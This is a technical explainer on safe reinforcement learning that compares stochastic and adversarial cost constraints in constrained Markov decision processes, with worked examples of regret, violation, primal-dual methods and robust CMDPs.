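# Stochastic and adversarial constraints in safe reinforcement learning

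## What does a constrained reinforcement learning agent have to learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn more numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, and limits how much of it the agent may incur. A self-driving car earns reward for progress along its route and incurs cost for coming too close to other cars. For a program that bids for advertising slots, the reward is clicks and the cost is the money it spends from its budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the fine-tuning of language models as another example, with a trade-off between being helpful and avoiding harmful or biased output.

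The agent usually does not know the cost in advance and has to learn it while acting. Theorists model this in two main ways. Stochastic constraints have costs drawn independently each episode from one fixed distribution, while adversarial constraints have costs that may change arbitrarily from episode to episode. Which assumption holds greatly affects how much reward the agent can earn and how well it can keep to its limit. Both assumptions are used with the same model of the task and the same measures of the learner's performance.

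### The constrained Markov decision process

Eitan Altman set out the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in 1999. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) calls it the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. The model has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state x, the next state is x' with probability P(x'|x,a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent plays T episodes, each starting in the same state and lasting L steps.

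In episode t, taking action a in state x brings a reward r_t(x,a) between 0 and 1 and a cost g_t(x,a) between −1 and 1, where g_t is called the constraint function. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost over an episode is at most 0. A problem with a different limit c per episode can be converted to this form by subtracting c/L from the cost of each of the L steps. A negative cost then means that the step's original cost was below c/L, its share of the limit. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the constraint works.

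The limit applies to an average over the randomness in the episode, so an individual run can exceed it. Wachi and colleagues list seven constraint formulations in common use, including this one. Others bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay below a threshold at every step. A limit on the average gives little protection when one bad moment can do irreversible damage, as when a robot arm exceeds its torque limit. It is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, which most of the methods below depend on.

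At the start of each episode, the environment fixes r_t and g_t. The agent then uses what it observed in earlier episodes to choose a policy π_t, which gives a probability for each action in each state. Over the next L steps, the agent draws its actions from π_t and the environment draws the next states from P. Papers differ in what feedback the agent gets afterwards. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) assumes full feedback, in which the agent sees the whole of r_t and g_t, including the values for actions it never took. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) assumes bandit feedback, in which the agent sees only the rewards and costs along the path it travelled, so a car that took the motorway learns nothing about the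 risk on the coast road that day.

### The best safe policy as a linear program

Suppose the agent already knew the transitions P, the average reward r̄ and the average cost ḡ. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it could then find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, choosing in each state the action with the highest expected total reward from there on. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a constraint can break this method. Whether the policy can include a costly action in one state without violating the constraint depends on how much cost the policy incurs in all the others, so the agent cannot choose the action for each state separately.

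Searching directly over policies is awkward too. The chance of being in a given state at step three is a sum of products of the action probabilities at steps one and two, so expected reward and expected cost are complicated functions of the policy.

A change of variables removes the difficulty. Let q(x,a) be the probability that the policy visits state x and takes action a there during an episode. The vector q of these probabilities is the policy's occupancy measure. To make it well defined, theorists arrange the states in layers, one per step, so that the agent can visit each state at only one step of the episode. Any episodic problem can be put in this form by making a separate copy of each state for every step. The entries of q sum to L, the number of steps, because the agent visits one state and takes one action at each step.

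Expected cost is linear in q, and the proof takes one line. The expected total cost is the sum over steps of the expected cost at that step. The expected cost at a step is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's cost times the probability that the agent is there. Adding up gives

ḡ·q = Σ ḡ(x,a) q(x,a),

with the sum running over all pairs (x,a). The same argument gives r̄·q for expected reward.

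Not every vector of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries must be non-negative, the probabilities in the first layer must sum to 1, and probability must flow correctly from layer to layer: the chance of being in state x equals the sum, over all pairs (x',a') in the layer before, of q(x',a') P(x|x',a'). These conditions are linear as well. The best safe policy therefore solves a linear program:

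maximise r̄·q over all valid occupancy measures q, subject to ḡ·q ≤ 0.

OPT denotes the program's value. Standard software solves such programs quickly when the numbers of states and actions are moderate. The solution q gives a policy that takes action a in state x with probability q(x,a) / q(x), where q(x) is the sum of q(x,a) over all actions.

### An example: fast and slow

The smallest useful example has one state, one step per episode, and two actions. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost +0.5, and "slow" has reward 0.2 and cost −0.5. The occupancy measure is then just the probability of each action, p for fast and 1 − p for slow.

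Suppose an agent chooses fast with probability p and slow otherwise. Fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.5, slow has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −0.5, and expected cost must not exceed 0. Expected reward is p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p, and expected cost is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5. The constraint allows p up to 0.5, and reward rises with p, so the best safe policy chooses fast and slow with equal probability and earns 0.6. Always choosing fast would break the limit, and always choosing slow would earn only 0.2. A constrained problem may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, although an unconstrained problem always has one, because reaching the limit exactly can require a mixture of actions.

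In this example, the agent that mixes equally satisfies the limit on expected cost in every episode, even though the coin comes up "fast" in about half of them and the agent then incurs +0.5.

### The price of cost

Solving the linear program afresh in every episode is expensive in large problems, and practical algorithms mostly take another route. They put a price λ ≥ 0 on cost and let the agent maximise reward minus priced cost, with no constraint at all:

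r̄·q − λ (ḡ·q).

This expression is the Lagrangian, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximizing it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r̄(x,a) − λ ḡ(x,a) for each action, so every standard method applies.

The agent still has to find the right multiplier λ. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least OPT, because the best safe policy has ḡ·q ≤ 0, so the constraint term cannot lower its value. If some policy in the CMDP strictly satisfies the constraint, the smallest such maximum over all λ ≥ 0 equals OPT, a property called strong duality.

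In the example, fast is worth 1 − 0.5λ and slow is worth 0.2 + 0.5λ. Fast is worth more until λ reaches 0.8, where both are worth 0.6, which equals OPT, as it should. Economists call this value of λ a shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable value improves as the constraint loosens. If the limit rises from 0 to 0.1, the agent can choose fast with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, and its reward rises from 0.60 to 0.68, a gain of 0.8 per unit of extra cost.

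The maximum size of the Lagrange multiplier depends on the Slater margin ρ, the largest slack any policy can leave in the constraint. When costs come from a fixed distribution with mean ḡ, ρ is the maximum of −ḡ·q over all policies. If there are several constraints, a policy's slack is the smallest of its slacks across them. In the example, the safest policy always chooses the slow action, so ρ = 0.5.

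At the optimal multiplier λ, the policy that attains the margin ρ has a Lagrangian value, its reward plus λρ, of at most OPT. So λ is at most the difference between OPT and that policy's reward, divided by ρ. Here this bound is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8, which is the exact value of λ. Because the total reward over an episode lies between 0 and L, λ never needs to exceed L/ρ. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses this bound to set the range of its multiplier.

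A small margin ρ can lead to a large Lagrange multiplier. If the two costs shrink to +0.01 and −0.01 and the rewards stay the same, the best policy is still the equal mix, but the multiplier that balances the two actions is now 40. An agent that misjudges a cost by 0.01 then misjudges the action's value by 0.4. This is one reason ρ appears in the denominator of so many guarantees.

Knowing the right value of λ does not quite solve the problem, either. At λ = 0.8 the agent is indifferent between fast and slow, and therefore between all mixtures of them, including the unsafe policy of always choosing fast. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where such indifference is a serious problem. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another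 region between them. A simple random policy does this perfectly, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for being in each region guarantees that the agent will learn it.

### Regret and violation

An agent that is still learning will make mistakes, and the theory needs to add them up. Write q_t for the occupancy measure of the policy that the agent plays in episode t. Its regret after T episodes is

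R_T = T·OPT − Σ r_t·q_t,

the reward that the best safe policy would have collected minus what the agent collected. That policy is the benchmark: somebody with hindsight could have picked it and played it throughout. Regret by itself says little about a constrained agent, because breaking the constraint pays. Always playing fast earns 1 per episode against the benchmark's 0.6, which makes the regret negative. So theorists track a second sum, the cumulative violation,

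V_T = Σ g_t·q_t,

and ask for both to stay small.

Small means sublinear, or growing more slowly than T, so that the average per episode goes to zero. The usual target is Õ(√T), where the O hides constant factors and the tilde hides logarithmic factors as well (Zuo and Stradi, 2026, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*). Ignoring those factors, a total of √T is 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode. After a million episodes it is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode. With a weaker guarantee of order T^(3/4), the average also goes to zero, but more slowly, and the total can reach 1,000 after only 10,000 episodes. These guarantees usually hold "with high probability", meaning that the designer picks a small chance of failure beforehand and the bound grows slightly as that chance shrinks.

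The cumulative violation is a signed sum, and this matters a great deal for safety. Suppose that over six episodes the agent's policies have expected costs

+0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5.

The sum is zero, although the agent broke its limit in three episodes out of six. Efroni and colleagues call this effect error cancellation. The alternative is positive violation, which counts only the episodes on the wrong side of the limit:

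V_T⁺ = Σ max(0, ḡ·q_t).

For the six episodes it comes to 1.5. This formula uses the mean cost ḡ, as Stradi and colleagues do for stochastic constraints. If it used g_t instead, a policy exactly at its limit would accumulate violation from noise alone, because the max would keep only the episodes where the cost came out high.

Over 1,000 episodes of the fast/slow problem, with costs that never change, the measures compare as follows.

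| What the agent plays | Reward | Regret | Cumulative violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1,000 | −400 | +500 | 500 |
| Always slow | 200 | +400 | −500 | 0 |
| Fast and slow in alternate episodes | 600 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Fast for 500 episodes, then slow for 500 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Equal mix in every episode | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and cumulative violation do not distinguish the last three rows. Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vehicle on a track, where driving with exaggerated care in the next episode does not undo having hit the wall in this one. The signed sum is therefore the wrong measure for collisions, but it is the right one for an advertising budget, where underspending today makes up for overspending yesterday.

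A bound on positive violation also limits how many episodes can have a high expected cost. If V_T⁺ is at most 100 over 10,000 episodes, then at most 1,000 of them can have had an expected cost above 0.1. A bound on V_T does not imply such a limit.

The alternating row looks contrived, but a common type of algorithm produces almost exactly that pattern. Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and the price together. After each episode they raise λ in proportion to the violation, or lower it in proportion to the slack, and never let it fall below zero:

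λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η g_t·q_t),

where η is a step size. Efroni and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between two players, one choosing policies to maximise the Lagrangian and the other choosing prices to minimise it.

Suppose we run this on the example with η = 0.3, starting from λ = 0, and the agent always takes the action worth more at the current λ. It plays fast six times, and λ rises by 0.15 each time until it reaches 0.90. Slow is then worth more, but one slow episode lowers λ to 0.75, which makes fast worth more again, and the agent alternates from then on. After 1,000 episodes it has played fast 503 times. Its regret is −2.4 and its cumulative violation is 3, both excellent, but its positive violation is 251.5 and still growing by 0.25 per episode on average.

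In this run, as long as λ is never clipped at zero, it equals η times the cumulative violation so far (0.90 = 0.3 × 3). Keeping λ bounded therefore keeps the cumulative violation bounded, and many proofs about primal-dual methods mainly show that λ stays bounded. The same identity does not bound positive violation. Müller and colleagues attribute this problem to the method itself, because the average of its policies converges to the best safe policy while the current policy keeps oscillating around it.

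### What the agent does not know

The example so far assumed that the agent knew its costs. A learning agent knows the states, the actions, the episode length and the limit, but not the transitions. The transitions matter for safety as much as for reward, because they determine the occupancy measure that a policy produces. Even if the agent knows exactly how bad a collision is, it cannot tell whether a policy is safe until it knows how often the policy ends in one.

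The agent also doesn't know the average cost. Suppose the action fast has a cost of +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.5. A few lucky episodes can make it look harmless. The error in an estimate from n observations shrinks roughly like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many observations. Under bandit feedback, the agent gets those observations only by playing fast, which it may have to ration. Efroni and colleagues note that exploration in a CMDP can be unsafe for this reason, and they accept some violation during learning as long as the total stays sublinear.

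The agent also does not know whether the average cost will stay the same. Suppose it has learned the example perfectly and mixes fast and slow equally, and the cost of fast then rises from +0.5 to +1. The equal mix now exceeds the limit by 0.25 in every episode. The best safe policy is now one-third fast and two-thirds slow, and it earns about 0.47, down from 0.6. The agent's estimates from before the change now lead it to the wrong policy. This cannot happen if every episode's cost comes from one fixed distribution, so old observations remain useful in that case, but if costs may change arbitrarily, past episodes guarantee nothing about the cost of the next one.

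## What is assumed when constraints are called stochastic or adversarial?

The stochastic and adversarial assumptions differ in where the constraint functions g_1, …, g_T come from. Theorists collect the functions for episode t in a constraint matrix G_t, which has m columns, one per constraint, and entries between −1 and 1.

### Draws from one distribution

Under stochastic constraints, the environment draws each G_t from the same probability distribution, independently of earlier episodes and of anything the agent has done. The agent does not know this distribution. Because expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, a policy's safety depends on the distribution only through its mean matrix Ḡ, so the agent needs only one average for each state-action pair and constraint.

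Each episode's matrix is drawn independently of the others, but the costs within a matrix can be correlated. For example, fog can raise the cost of every road on the same day. If foggy days come in runs, however, the draws are no longer independent, because today's cost helps predict tomorrow's, even when the long-run share of foggy days never changes.

### Any sequence of costs

Under adversarial constraints, G_1, …, G_T can be any sequence of matrices with entries in the allowed range. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2025) uses "adversarial" to mean that no statistical assumption is made. Nobody has to be working against the agent. A regulator who tightens a limit twice a year, brakes that wear out and a week of fog all produce adversarial constraints in this sense. The word still fits because the proofs must hold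 for every sequence, including the one an enemy would choose.

A guarantee for every sequence also covers sequences drawn from a fixed distribution, so stochastic rewards need no separate analysis. Stradi and colleagues, in *Beyond Slater's Condition*, treat only adversarial rewards and obtain the stochastic case from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms can stray from its expectation. A fixed policy's total reward over T episodes differs from T times its mean by an amount of order L√T, so a regret bound of order √T still holds. Treating only adversarial constraints, however, would give much weaker guarantees than stochastic constraints allow, because Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and low violation against every sequence of constraints.

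In both models, the transition probabilities P usually stay the same from episode to episode, so a given policy has the same occupancy measure in every episode. The agent has to learn P, but what it learns stays valid even when the costs change. A new speed limit fits the adversarial model because it changes the cost of driving at 60, but black ice does not because it changes where the car ends up after braking.

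### Can the adversary react to the agent?

An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, while an adaptive adversary can choose each G_t after seeing how the agent behaved in earlier episodes. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) treats these as two ends of a scale, from no memory of past play to unlimited memory. *Beyond Slater's Condition* allows costs that depend on past actions, but the environment still fixes the costs for an episode before the agent acts in it. An adversary that knows the algorithm may be able to work out the policy π_t, but it cannot know which actions the agent will sample from it.

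For some algorithms, an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices (an adaptive adversary) is little harder to handle than one that does not (an oblivious adversary). *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that low regret against oblivious adversaries carries over to adaptive ones when the learner adds fresh random noise to its record of past results each round before choosing a strategy. The learner chooses its next strategy using only past rewards and new noise, so an adaptive adversary learns nothing useful by watching it.

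When constraints depend on a learner's behaviour, it can have low regret and still earn much less than it could have. In the fast/slow problem, fast has reward 1 and cost +0.5, and slow has reward 0.2 and cost −0.5. Suppose a regulator permanently raises the cost of fast to +1 once the agent's policy has broken the limit in ten episodes. A learner that starts with ten episodes of fast faces the higher cost from then on. The best safe mix under that cost earns only about 0.47 per episode, and if the learner settles on this mix, its regret is close to zero. An agent that mixed fast and slow equally from the start would never have triggered the change and would have earned 0.6 per episode. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner earns about 1,300 less than this agent. Its regret does not reflect this shortfall, because regret compares the learner with other policies on the sequence of costs that the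 learner's own behaviour produced.

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) introduced policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what another policy would have earned if the adversary had reacted to that policy instead. The paper also proves that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. This is because the learner's first few experiments can have permanent consequences, as in the regulator example, and the learner can't know this beforehand.

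Learning is easier if the adversary has a short memory. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines an m-memory-bounded adversary as one whose response is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies. If the learner keeps the same policy for more than m episodes, the response stops changing, and the learner can measure how well the policy performs against it. The 2012 paper repeats choices in blocks for this reason, and so turns a regret bound of order T^q into a policy regret bound of order T^(1/(2−q)). For example, √T becomes T^(2/3). These results concern rewards without constraints.

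Research on constrained MDPs mostly uses ordinary regret, so its regret bounds guarantee less than they seem to when costs react to the agent. The violation bounds do not have this problem, because cumulative violation involves no comparison with a different history.

### The average-feasible benchmark

The benchmark is the best solution of the linear program for known rewards and costs, and the two assumptions put different averages into it. Germano and colleagues define them as

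Ḡ = E[G] for stochastic constraints, and

Ḡ = (1/T) Σ G_t for adversarial constraints.

They treat rewards in the same way.

The mean of a distribution is fixed before the first episode, so the agent can estimate it more accurately as it collects data, but the time average also depends on future episodes. Suppose fast costs +1 in each of the first 500 episodes out of 1,000, while slow always costs −0.5. The final average cost of fast could still be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the benchmark always plays fast and gets a reward of 1 per episode. If it is 1, the benchmark plays fast a third of the time and gets an average reward of 0.47. The agent cannot tell from the first 500 episodes which benchmark it will be compared with.

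The benchmark only has to be safe on average across episodes. Suppose the cost of fast drops to 0 in the last 500 episodes, so that it averages 0.5. The benchmark then plays fast half the time and earns 0.6. Its expected cost is +0.25 in each of the first 500 episodes, which breaks the limit, and −0.25 in each of the last 500. A policy that has to satisfy the constraint in every episode can play fast only a third of the time, and earns 0.47. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues also use this policy as a weaker benchmark, against which sublinear regret and sublinear violation become possible together.

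Like cumulative violation, the average-feasible benchmark is better suited to limits on spending than to limits on collisions. A fleet operator would be unlikely to accept a policy that caused too many crashes in winter, even if having fewer in summer brought the average within the limit.

### The Slater margin takes the worst episode

The Slater margin ρ changes as well. Under stochastic constraints it measures a policy's slack at the mean cost, but under adversarial constraints Germano and colleagues measure the slack in the policy's worst episode. With one constraint, this gives

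ρ = max over q of min over t of −g_t·q.

The same policy q has to leave the slack in every episode, and it cannot adjust as the costs change.

The two differ if we change the example slightly, so that fast always has a cost of +0.5, while slow has a cost of −0.9 in odd episodes and −0.1 in even ones.

- **Margin under the average cost:** slow costs −0.5 on average, so ρ = 0.5.
- **Margin over all episodes:** slow leaves a slack of only 0.1 in even episodes, so ρ = 0.1.

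The adversarial margin is never larger than the stochastic one, because a policy's slack in its worst episode is at most its average slack. A single episode can also eliminate the adversarial margin. If fast has a cost of +0.5 and slow has a cost of +0.1 in one episode out of a million, no policy is safe in every episode and the margin is no longer positive, although the average cost barely changes.

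Germano and colleagues prove their √T bounds assuming that the margin ρ is at least L√(20m)/T^(1/8), where L is the episode length, m is the number of constraints, and T is the number of episodes. With one constraint and a margin of L/2, T must be at least about 41 million to meet this condition.

*Beyond Slater's Condition* uses a stricter margin for adversarial constraints, measuring the slack at the worst state-action pair the policy ever visits rather than over a whole episode. A policy that takes two steps per episode, with costs of −0.8 and +0.2, has a slack of 0.6 over the episode, but its second step means it is not strictly safe under this definition. A positive margin requires a policy whose every action is safe in every episode. Many tasks have such a policy, for example leaving the robot switched off, but there may be none for a car already on the motorway.

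### Four combinations of rewards and constraints

Rewards can also be stochastic or adversarial, independently of the constraints. If an advertising program faces stable click rates but the platform keeps changing its rules, it is reasonable to model the rewards as stochastic and the constraints as adversarial. A delivery robot that works in a fixed building but serves changing customers is closer to having adversarial rewards and stochastic constraints.

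| | Stochastic constraints | Adversarial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| **Stochastic rewards** | Efroni and colleagues, 2020; Zheng and Ratliff, 2020 | Germano and colleagues, 2024 |
| **Adversarial rewards** | Wei and colleagues, 2018; Qiu and colleagues, 2020 | Germano and colleagues, 2024 |

Work on adversarial rewards with stochastic constraints began with easier versions of the problem. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the 2018 paper assumed known transitions and full feedback. By 2025, Stradi and three co-authors had obtained sublinear regret and sublinear positive violation with bandit feedback, and Zuo and Stradi continued this work in 2026.

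Researchers introduced adversarial constraints to CMDPs six years after adversarial rewards. The 2009 impossibility theorem explains much of the delay, since it holds even for problems with a single state. Germano and colleagues covered both stochastic and adversarial rewards in one paper by accepting only a fraction of the benchmark's reward when constraints are adversarial. A year later, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues extended the results from full to bandit feedback. Other researchers studied an intermediate setting, in which rewards and constraints can change by a limited total amount.

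*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) reports regret and violation of order √T even when costs are adversarial, and without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The theorem rules out such bounds in general against the average-feasible benchmark, so they require a more restricted benchmark. Results on adversarial constraints are therefore hard to compare without knowing which policy the learner competes with.

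### Robust CMDPs and the worst case in a fixed set

Researchers also use worst-case language for a different problem, in which an agent trains in a simulator that may be wrong about the real world. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that crashes because its battery runs out sooner than it did in the simulator. A robust CMDP handles this with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities. Write q^{P,π} for the occupancy measure of policy π under transitions P. With a known reward r and cost g, the problem is

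max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of r·q^{P,π},

subject to max over P in 𝒫 of g·q^{P,π} ≤ 0.

The policy must satisfy the constraint under every model in the set 𝒫, and the objective is its lowest reward across those models. 𝒫 often contains all the models within some distance of a nominal model, which the designer estimates from the simulator. If 𝒫 contains a single model, the problem is an ordinary CMDP.

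Suppose, in the fast/slow problem, that fast leads to a near miss half the time, that a near miss costs +1 and a clear run costs 0, and that slow always costs −0.5. An agent that trusts this model plays fast and slow equally often and earns a reward of 0.6. A robust agent that allows for near-miss probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 must assume that fast has an average cost of 0.6, so it plays fast with probability 5/11 and earns about 0.56. It gives up about 0.04 of reward per episode to meet the constraint over the whole range. If the true probability is 0.8, however, its expected cost is about +0.09 in every episode, and nothing in a robust plan corrects this.

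Robust problems are harder to solve than ordinary CMDPs. The Lagrangian method combines reward and weighted cost into a single reward, but the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost, in which case the combination does not correspond to any single model. Wang and colleagues show that strong duality can fail as a result. They also criticise earlier heuristics, including the one in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), for ignoring that the worst model changes with the policy.

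The right kind of policy is also different, because the agent may need to remember what it has received. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, construct a task where chance first gives the agent one unit of reward or one unit of a required resource, and the agent then chooses one more unit of either. It needs at least one unit of the resource on average. An agent that remembers what it received can take the other and end up with one of each, whatever the odds. If the agent has no memory and the odds may lie anywhere between 40:60 and 60:40, it must choose the resource with probability at least 0.6 to be safe in the worst case, and can then be sure of only 0.8 units of reward on average. Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining budget to the state.

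Other recent work aims to improve the algorithms. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) trains the policy and the transition model against each other. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides the uncertainty set into levels at increasing distances from the nominal model. The definition of the problem has stayed much the same. The benchmark library *RobustRLlib* (2026) still describes robust safe methods as satisfying cost constraints across a prescribed set of dynamics.

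In the basic model, the adversary picks one P from the set before play and keeps it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which this assumption greatly changes how much reward the agent can earn. One of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the adversary decides which. The agent then returns to the start and chooses again. If the adversary's choice is permanent, the agent can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, this earns about 4.29 on average. If the adversary can switch each time, the agent can do no better than keep guessing, which earns about 2.37.

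For many robust problems, though, fixed and changing models give the same worst case. Designers usually choose rectangular sets, which let the adversary pick the transitions for each state-action pair separately. Grand-Clément proves that, for such sets, a fixed policy has the same worst-case return whether the transitions stay fixed or change at every step within the set. A robust plan can therefore protect against some change over time from the first episode, which no learning algorithm can do without prior knowledge.

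The protection covers only what is in the set. The set could also include uncertain costs, but to cover an arbitrary sequence of them, it would have to contain every cost function with values between −1 and 1. One of these functions assigns a cost of +1 to every action in every state. Under it, every policy has an expected cost of L, so no policy satisfies the robust constraint. Online learning avoids this by judging the agent afterwards on the costs that occurred, rather than requiring safety under every possible cost.

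## How does an agent learn constraints that are independent noisy draws?

Under stochastic constraints, an agent can learn the costs by averaging those it observes for each state-action pair. It also needs a bound on the error of each average, because that error determines how far a policy that looks safe may exceed the limit.

### Averages and confidence widths

Let N be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state x, and let ĝ(x,a) be the average of the costs it observed there. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent draws from a bounded range lies far from their mean. For costs between −1 and 1 it gives

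P(|ĝ − ḡ| ≥ w) ≤ 2 exp(−N w²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for w gives a 95% confidence interval that extends a distance w on either side of the average:

w = √(2 ln 40 / N) ≈ 2.72/√N.

The width w is about 0.27 after 100 visits and 0.027 after 10,000. If an agent has tried the fast action 100 times at an average cost of 0.45, it can be 95% confident that the mean lies between 0.18 and 0.72. The agent then knows that always playing fast is unsafe, but not how often it can play fast.

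This interval covers one estimate at one moment, but the proofs require the intervals for all estimates to hold in every episode. The usual solution is to divide the 5% chance of failure among them. With 100 state-action pairs and 10,000 episodes, there are a million estimates, so each gets a failure chance of one in 20 million. The width rises only from 2.72/√N to 5.92/√N because it depends on the logarithm of the failure chance. The number of visits N is also random, since the agent decides where to go partly based on the costs it has seen. Efroni and colleagues handle this by requiring the interval to hold for every possible value of N.

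The √T in the guarantees comes from adding up the widths. Suppose an agent takes one action in every episode and exceeds its limit each time by the current width. The sum of 1/√N for N from 1 to T is at most 2√T, so the total excess is at most 5.4√T. Over 10,000 episodes that is about 543, or 0.054 per episode. If the agent divides its visits among many state-action pairs, it learns about each one more slowly. The total is largest when it spreads its visits evenly. It is then proportional to √(|X||A|LT), where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so it still grows as √T.

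### The optimistic linear program

Efroni and colleagues' first method solves the linear program for the best safe policy in every episode, using estimates of the unknown quantities. It lowers the cost estimate to ĝ − w and raises the average reward by its own width. These optimistic estimates make the agent try actions it knows little about. If such an action turns out to be costly, the agent's new observations correct the estimate.

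The transitions are unknown too, so the program also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities from a range around the observed frequencies. Multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown occupancies would make the problem non-linear. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by using the variable z(x,a,x'), the probability that the agent visits x, takes a and lands in x'.

The proof is short if we take the transitions as known and suppose that all the confidence intervals hold. The best safe policy has an optimistic cost no higher than its true cost, which is at most 0. The program can therefore always choose that policy, and so the optimistic value of its solution is at least OPT. Write g̲_t for the optimistic cost estimates in episode t. The true expected cost of the chosen policy is

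ḡ·q_t = (ḡ − g̲_t)·q_t + g̲_t·q_t.

The last term is at most 0 because the program imposes this constraint. The term before it lies between 0 and 2w_t·q_t, where w_t is the vector of widths. In every episode, the policy therefore exceeds the limit by at most twice its expected total width. Adding up the widths over all episodes gives a positive violation of Õ(√T), and the same argument for rewards gives regret of Õ(√T).

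In the fast/slow example, suppose the agent's averages are exactly right and both have width w. The optimistic constraint then allows the agent to play fast with probability 0.5 + w. After 100 observations of each action, it plays fast 77% of the time and has an expected cost of +0.27. After 10,000, it plays fast 52.7% of the time and has an expected cost of +0.027. The agent's expected cost approaches the limit from above and may be slightly over it in nearly every episode, even though its positive violation is sublinear. To stay safe in every episode, an agent has to raise its cost estimates instead of lowering them, and start with some knowledge of a safe policy.

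Most of Efroni and colleagues' bound comes from errors in estimating the transitions. An error in a cost estimate affects one step, while an error in a transition estimate can lead the agent to the wrong states for the rest of the episode. For a fixed number of states at each step, the cost errors add a term that grows like L√T, and the transition errors add one that grows like L²√T.

The program is also large, with about two million variables for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. A variant needs only about 20,000 because it includes the uncertainty about transitions in the cost and reward estimates. Its bound has the same √T term, but larger terms that do not depend on T.

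The proof relies on independent draws for its confidence intervals. Suppose the mean cost of fast is 0.5 for the first 500 visits and 1 afterwards. After 1,000 visits, the average cost is about 0.75, plus or minus 0.086, so the agent is confident that the cost is below 0.84. Its upper bound stays below the true cost of 1 until about 8,500 visits, so until then the agent underestimates how unsafe fast can be.

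### Primal-dual learning

Efroni and colleagues' primal-dual method avoids the linear program. It combines the multiplier update, which raises λ after a violation and lowers it after slack, with a gradual policy update:

π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x) exp(β Q_t(x,a)).

Here Q_t(x,a) is the estimated total of reward minus λ_t times cost if the agent takes a in x and then follows π_t, and β is a step size. When λ = 0 in the fast/slow example, fast is worth 0.8 more than slow, so with β = 0.1 the odds of playing fast grow by a factor of about 1.08 per episode. The odds shrink once λ passes 0.8. The agent only has to evaluate its current policy, which takes one backward pass through the steps of the episode.

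The proof relies on both updates having low regret. Suppose for simplicity that the agent knows the mean costs, and let q* be the occupancy measure of the best safe policy. For some constant C, the argument goes as follows.

1. **The policy update does nearly as well as q\* on priced reward:** Σ (r̄ − λ_t ḡ)·q* − Σ (r̄ − λ_t ḡ)·q_t ≤ C√T.
2. **The best safe policy has ḡ·q\* ≤ 0.** The term −λ_t ḡ·q* is therefore never negative, and dropping it leaves R_T + Σ λ_t ḡ·q_t ≤ C√T.
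3. **The multiplier update does nearly as well as any fixed λ between 0 and a cap λ_max:** λV_T − Σ λ_t ḡ·q_t ≤ C√T.

Adding the last two inequalities gives R_T + λV_T ≤ 2C√T for every λ from 0 to the cap λ_max. Setting λ = 0 bounds the regret by 2C√T. The optimal multiplier λ* is a shadow price, so exceeding the limit by v per episode can raise the reward by at most λ*v. The regret is therefore at least −λ*V_T when V_T is positive. Setting λ = λ_max then gives (λ_max − λ*)V_T ≤ 2C√T, which bounds the violation as long as λ_max is above λ*.

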